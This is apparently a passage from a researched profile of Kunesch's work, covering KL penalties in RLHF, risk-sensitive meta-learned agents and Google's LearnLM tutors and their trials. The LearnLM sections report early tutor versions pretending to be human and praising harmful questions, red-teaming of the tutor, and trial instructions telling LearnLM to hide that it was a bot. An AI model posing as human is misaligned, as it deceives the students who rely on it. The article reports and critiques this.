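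The group mentioned that the result is particularly relevant to learning from human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains on the predicted scores. These scores can be badly wrong for unusual answers. The formula suggests why the penalty helps. With β = 1, the opponent can lower the reward by at most 0.69 for an action with a default probability of ½, but by up to 6.9 for one with a default probability of 0.001. The penalty therefore guards most against high scores for actions the agent would rarely have taken by default.

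According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most RLHF systems still used such a penalty in 2026. This is not a sign of the 2022 paper's influence, because the paper explained a common practice and did not introduce it. Other recent work applies the caution to the reward scores instead. In the experiments in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the penalty greatly improved results with an ordinary reward model, but the language model did better without it when the reward model was trained to score pessimistically. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) models an opponent who alters the beliefs about each answer's reward. This gives the cautious form of the free energy, which lowers an answer's score when its reward is uncertain.

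*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) is more critical of the penalty, calling it a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a faulty reward without correcting the fault. The paper also cites large training runs that succeeded without a penalty. One of them used rewards calculated by fixed rules, which are less prone to the errors of a learned reward model. The criticism is consistent with the 2022 theorem, whose guarantee applies only if the true reward lies within the limit, and nobody can check that without knowing the true reward.

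Tampering with what an agent observes is a separate danger. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) addresses it by penalising the difference between the agent's behaviour under normal inputs and under worst-case altered inputs.

### Known odds and unknown odds

Economists distinguish risk from ambiguity, an idea that goes back to Frank Knight. Roulette involves risk, because nobody knows where the ball will land but anyone can calculate the odds. Predicting which party will hold the US presidency in six years involves ambiguity, because the odds can't be calculated in the same way.

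In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg argued that people treat known and unknown odds differently. Suppose one urn holds five red and five green marbles, and another holds ten red and green marbles in unknown proportions. Many people choose the first urn when drawing green wins a prize, as if the second held fewer than five green marbles. They also choose the first when red wins, as if the second held fewer than five red ones. No single belief about the second urn explains both choices, but they make sense if people consider several possible mixtures and judge each bet by the worst mixture for it.

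In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) wanted agents to respond to gaps in their own knowledge. The safety problem was that most machine-learning models cannot detect these gaps. Kunesch is third of the fourteen authors and one of three credited with equal contributions, which is the clearest evidence that Kunesch had a leading role in the group's work.

The starting point was meta-learning, which *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) defines as learning a learning algorithm through repeated interaction instead of designing one by hand. An agent with a memory trains on many randomly drawn tasks and learns to adapt within each. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues had found in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) that such agents come to act like ideal Bayesian reasoners, who choose the action with the best probability-weighted average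 outcome. An agent that acts this way ignores how widely outcomes vary and treats estimated odds as if they were known.

To make agents sensitive to risk, the group rigged the training world. After each action, a program drew several possible outcomes, looked up the value V that the agent itself gave to each, and picked one with probability proportional to exp(βV). With a negative β, things tended to go wrong for the agent. It learned to value an option at roughly

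mean + β × variance

This formula has no ½, so the same β has twice the effect it had in the 2021 paper. At β = −1, gamble B from the earlier example would be worth 10 − 9 = 1 instead of 5.5. Bad luck in training makes the agent careful while it still maximises its average reward, so it needs no special rule for caution.

The group tested this with urns of ten marbles, where green paid 1, red cost 1 and white paid nothing. The agents chose between an urn of white marbles and each of the 66 possible mixtures. At β = −1 they usually took the white urn. As β rose, they chose the mixed urn more often, especially when its payoffs varied a lot. The pattern was similar when the agents could not see the contents and had to learn them over twenty draws. At β = 0 they were nearly neutral.

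For ambiguity, the group first trained twenty networks separately, each from a different random start, on red, green and white marbles. The networks produced similar valuations for these colours, but different ones for a colour that was not in their training. A further agent received the average and spread of the networks' valuations, but no direct information about the marbles. It trained on urns that also contained blue marbles, which were new to the twenty networks, and so learned what usually follows when their valuations differ.

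The test used yellow marbles, which neither the networks nor the further agent had seen. The networks' outputs differed more when an urn held more of them. Agents that had been penalised for blue marbles avoided the yellow ones, while agents that had been well rewarded for blue marbles sought them out. The group found the same effect in a small room where agents moved around collecting marbles. Agents that had been penalised for blue marbles picked up fewer of the unfamiliar grey ones, but also slightly fewer of the green ones, which were worth collecting.

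These agents' reaction to novelty comes from experience with a single unfamiliar colour. An agent that learned that blue marbles give high rewards will approach the next unfamiliar object, even if it is dangerous. The method also fails if the networks agree on a wrong answer, because the further agent gets no warning. Giving that agent a direct view of its surroundings would let it adapt its caution to the situation, but Grau-Moya and colleagues warned that it might then learn to ignore the networks. They left that problem to future work.

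*Beyond Bayes-optimality* appears to be the last paper Kunesch wrote with the group. Ortega later worked at Kosen Labs as vice-president of research, and then at Daios. He does not say when he left DeepMind or what became of the team. Grau-Moya continued to work on meta-learning. The online publication list *Jordi Grau-Moya* includes a May 2025 paper that uses meta-learning to explain how language models learn from their prompts, and an April 2025 paper on how reinforcement learning affects the decisions such models make.

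## LearnLM, from 2024: tutoring models and the present role

By May 2024 Kunesch was helping to lead a much larger project, Google's attempt to build an AI tutor. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (Jurenka, Kunesch et al., 2024) presented the first version. Irina Jurenka and Kunesch, the first two of its 74 authors, share equal credit, and each was a technical or research lead.

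The project started from a conflict between helping and teaching. Developers train chatbots to be helpful, which usually means giving people the answer they ask for. A student who pastes in a homework problem then misses the practice the homework was meant to provide, and may wrongly believe they have mastered the subject.

### Learning to teach from examples

The group first held two workshops in the UK, one with 60 learners, mainly university students, and one with 34 educators, mainly science and maths teachers. Learners were less afraid of being judged when they asked an AI for help. Educators worried about invented facts, cheating and long "wall-of-text" answers. In separate sessions, three adults learning to program chatted with a simulated AI tutor, with team members writing its replies. These learners did not want the tutor to give too much away, because they took pride in solving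 problems themselves.

The easiest way to make a chatbot teach is to give it written instructions, called a prompt. This worked for simple things, such as matching the vocabulary to a student's age, but the group found most aspects of good teaching too subtle to write down, and the model followed the instructions inconsistently. So they turned to fine-tuning, training an existing model further on examples of the desired behaviour.

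Good examples of tutoring were scarce, so the group paid human tutors and learners to chat online. These conversations went off topic and varied in quality, and only the first two of the model's five versions were trained on them. Later versions used conversations between two AI models playing tutor and learner, maths solutions rewritten as dialogues, and a small number of "golden" conversations written with teachers. The golden conversations mostly taught the model style, such as when to pause, while the more artificial ones taught it skills such as finding a student's mistake.

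In the role-played conversations, the tutor got information from a program about what the learner was doing, such as making a mistake on purpose. A real tutor has to work this out. In a 2021 paper with Ortega, Kunesch had warned about models that imitate someone who knows more than the models do. The learner's own message normally shows the mistake, so this problem should be small here.

### What the first evaluations found

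The fifth version, LearnLM-Tutor, was a fine-tuned Gemini 1.0. The group compared it with an ordinary Gemini 1.0 that had a detailed tutoring prompt, using seven benchmarks that combined human ratings with automatic scores. These were the statistically significant differences in the human ratings, all in favour of LearnLM-Tutor:

| Judges | What they rated | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
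| Learners | Their own 45-minute session, on seven questions | One: more confidence in using what they had learned |
| Teachers | Single messages, on nine teaching skills | One: promoting engagement |
| Teachers | Whole conversations, on a longer list of qualities | Two: asking questions and giving the student openings |
| Teachers | Pairs of conversations side by side, on five questions | Four, all except accuracy |

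The ratings are good evidence that fine-tuning made the model more engaging, but not that students learned more, since none of them measured what students knew afterwards. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to LearnLM-Tutor, because ordinary Gemini had been trained on human preferences and the tutor's extra training did not include that step.

The automatic scores came from another language model, which graded each reply on one narrow skill and was often given the correct solution. These grades rose along with the teachers' ratings from version to version. But the group had used the grades to guide development, so a high final grade is weaker evidence than a teacher's preference. A different automatic test measured the probability each model assigned to messages that human tutors had written, adjusted for how well it predicted ordinary conversation. LearnLM-Tutor scored higher than the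 prompted Gemini (p = 0.04).

The final version did worse than earlier ones on one quality because it gave answers away more quickly. This was partly deliberate. Users had complained that earlier versions slowed their learning and frustrated them by asking unnecessary questions. A tutor that never gives an answer can also fail a student, and the LearnLM team faced this difficulty again in each of its later studies.

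The group also offered the tutor to students on an introductory programming course at Arizona State University. Of the 113 who signed up, 74 used it. In interviews with ten of them, nine preferred it to the other help available, mainly because it answered immediately. Five felt they had to check its answers or could not trust them. Three doubted they could keep learning to code without it, and such dependence was one of the risks the group had set out to avoid.

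### Safety problems that teaching created

Jurenka and colleagues wrote safety rules for tutoring to supplement Gemini's own. For example, the tutor had to attribute opinions to their source and teach everyone equally well. Human testers tried to make it break the rules through their questions and choice of lesson material. An automatic search also looked for violations over several turns. It turned the tutor's replies into new learner questions, collected several answers to each, kept the worst and repeated.

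The fine-tuning itself caused some of the problems. Many training examples contained warm responses to questions, meant to encourage students to ask more, so early versions praised harmful questions before declining to answer them. On a set of such questions, the rate of praise fell from 73% in the first version to 2% in the last. The largest of the later drops, from 43% to 8%, came with the first version trained on special safety examples.

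The group also tested whether the tutor pretended to be human. The first version did so in 62% of test cases, probably because it had trained only on chats with human tutors. The second version, which also trained on other examples, did so in 2%. Low rates on these tests show that the group fixed the failures it knew about, but there could be others it did not test for.

### Following the teacher's instructions

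In December 2024 the team changed its approach. *LearnLM* (2024), by Google's LearnLM team, lists Kunesch as a core contributor, meaning someone with a "direct and significant impact" on the work. The paper lists names alphabetically and does not specify what each person did.

After the first report, the team heard from schools, companies and government agencies, and held more than 20 follow-up interviews. The team concluded that no single definition of good teaching would suit every age, subject, language and culture. Teachers and developers mostly wanted a model that reliably followed their own instructions, such as "do not give away the answer", even when students tried to get around them.

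The team called this "pedagogical instruction following". Each training conversation now began with an instruction describing the teaching in that conversation. The instruction had to be specific, because a model learns to ignore vague instructions that don't help it predict what the tutor writes next. The team also added training on human preferences (RLHF), with raters judging how well each reply followed its instruction. This worked much better than examples alone, since preferences can capture fine differences in how a tutor applies an instruction over a long conversation.

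The new approach also removed an obstacle to training Gemini itself on the teaching data. Without instructions, examples that give the answer directly would contradict examples that hold it back. An instruction at the start of each conversation lets the model learn when to do each. The team therefore mixed its data into Gemini's own training instead of fine-tuning a finished model, so that the model would not lose other abilities.

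To evaluate LearnLM, the team wrote 49 scenarios, each with a subject, a learning goal and a type of student. Educators played the student with two unnamed models in turn, and other experts read the conversations and compared the tutors on a seven-point scale. The team collected 2,360 conversations and 10,192 assessments. The experts preferred LearnLM to OpenAI's GPT-4o by an average of 31%, to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11% and to Gemini 1.5 Pro by 13%. These figures measure the average strength of preference, not the share of comparisons won.

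The 13% figure is the most informative, because LearnLM was built from Gemini 1.5 Pro and the two differed mainly in the teaching data. But the educators who played the students showed no substantial preference between LearnLM and either Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude. Those who chose LearnLM often said it made them work for the answer, while one complained that it withheld help from a student who clearly needed it.

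### The arena

By May 2025 the team had merged LearnLM's teaching abilities into the main Gemini models. *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025), led by Kevin McKee with Kunesch again a core contributor, repeated the two-stage comparison with newer models. Experts preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro in 73.2% of match-ups, excluding ties. But the educators who played students ranked it level with ChatGPT-4o for helping them reach their goals. One of them wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but thought it was a poor tutor.

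The results of both evaluations therefore depend on who judges. The experts know more about teaching, but they judged by principles that the team had also trained its model to follow. Measuring what students learn avoids this problem.

### The UK classroom trial

The team did that with Eedi, a British company whose maths platform offers lessons and online tutors. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (December 2025) reports a trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. McKee and Eedi's Bibi Groot led the research, and Kunesch is one of Google's 13 core contributors.

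The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025. When a student got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform gave them help and let them try again. For 91 students, the help was a hint written in advance. The other 74 had live chats, each randomly assigned to either a human tutor working alone or one supervising LearnLM. In the supervised chats, LearnLM drafted every message, and the tutor approved, edited or replaced it before the student saw it.

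Tutors approved 76.4% of the 3,617 drafts with no changes or with changes of only one or two characters, often to delete an emoji. A later review found five factual errors and nothing harmful. Pacing was the most common reason for an edit, at 44.3%, because LearnLM kept asking questions after a student had understood or lost patience.

| Result after help | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with supervisor |
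|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the original mistake | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Answered any later question in the unit correctly | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Answered the first question of the next unit correctly | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the most important, because the students answered a new question on a new topic without help. Students tutored by supervised LearnLM did 5.5 percentage points better than those taught by human tutors alone, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points. The team calculated a 93.6% probability that supervised LearnLM was better by any amount. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, and it comes from only 74 students. The advantage of supervised LearnLM over written hints is much more certain.

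The trial also tested LearnLM together with the tutors, who changed about a quarter of its messages, rather than on its own. Some tutors said they had picked up new ways of asking questions from the drafts. If they used these when working alone, the measured difference would be smaller than the true one. The trial also could not measure the effect of months with one kind of tutor, because the same students had both kinds of chat.

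Google's *Our latest commitments in AI and learning* reported the 5.5 points without the interval. It compared students tutored by LearnLM with "students who worked with human tutors alone", as if they were separate groups, though it mentioned that teachers supervised the chats.

The instructions for the trial show a drawback of letting whoever writes the prompt decide how a model behaves. They required LearnLM to play a named tutor and not let students know it was a bot. One suggested reply to rude students was that they were speaking to a real person. In 2024 the team had counted pretending to be human as a failure. The trial had some safeguards, since students knew that their tutors might use AI and a real tutor approved every message. Without a supervisor, following the same instructions would deceive students.

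Google planned further trials in the US, the UK, India and Sierra Leone. The review *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a LearnLM team trial in 48 maths classrooms in Sierra Leone, where some classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half their weekly lessons for eight weeks. A larger comparison, *StudentBench* (2026), supports the more modest reading of the UK result, that AI tutoring can match human tutoring. Across 2,383 participants and 13 AI tutors, AI and human tutoring produced statistically equivalent gains on the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate study.

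### The latest record of Kunesch's work

The UK trial paper of December 2025 is the latest known document that names Kunesch. It lists Kunesch on "the Google team" without a job title or division, while the May 2024 report gives the affiliation as Google DeepMind. Web, news and research-paper searches for Kunesch's name found no role dated 2026 and no personal statement by Kunesch about AI or its risks.
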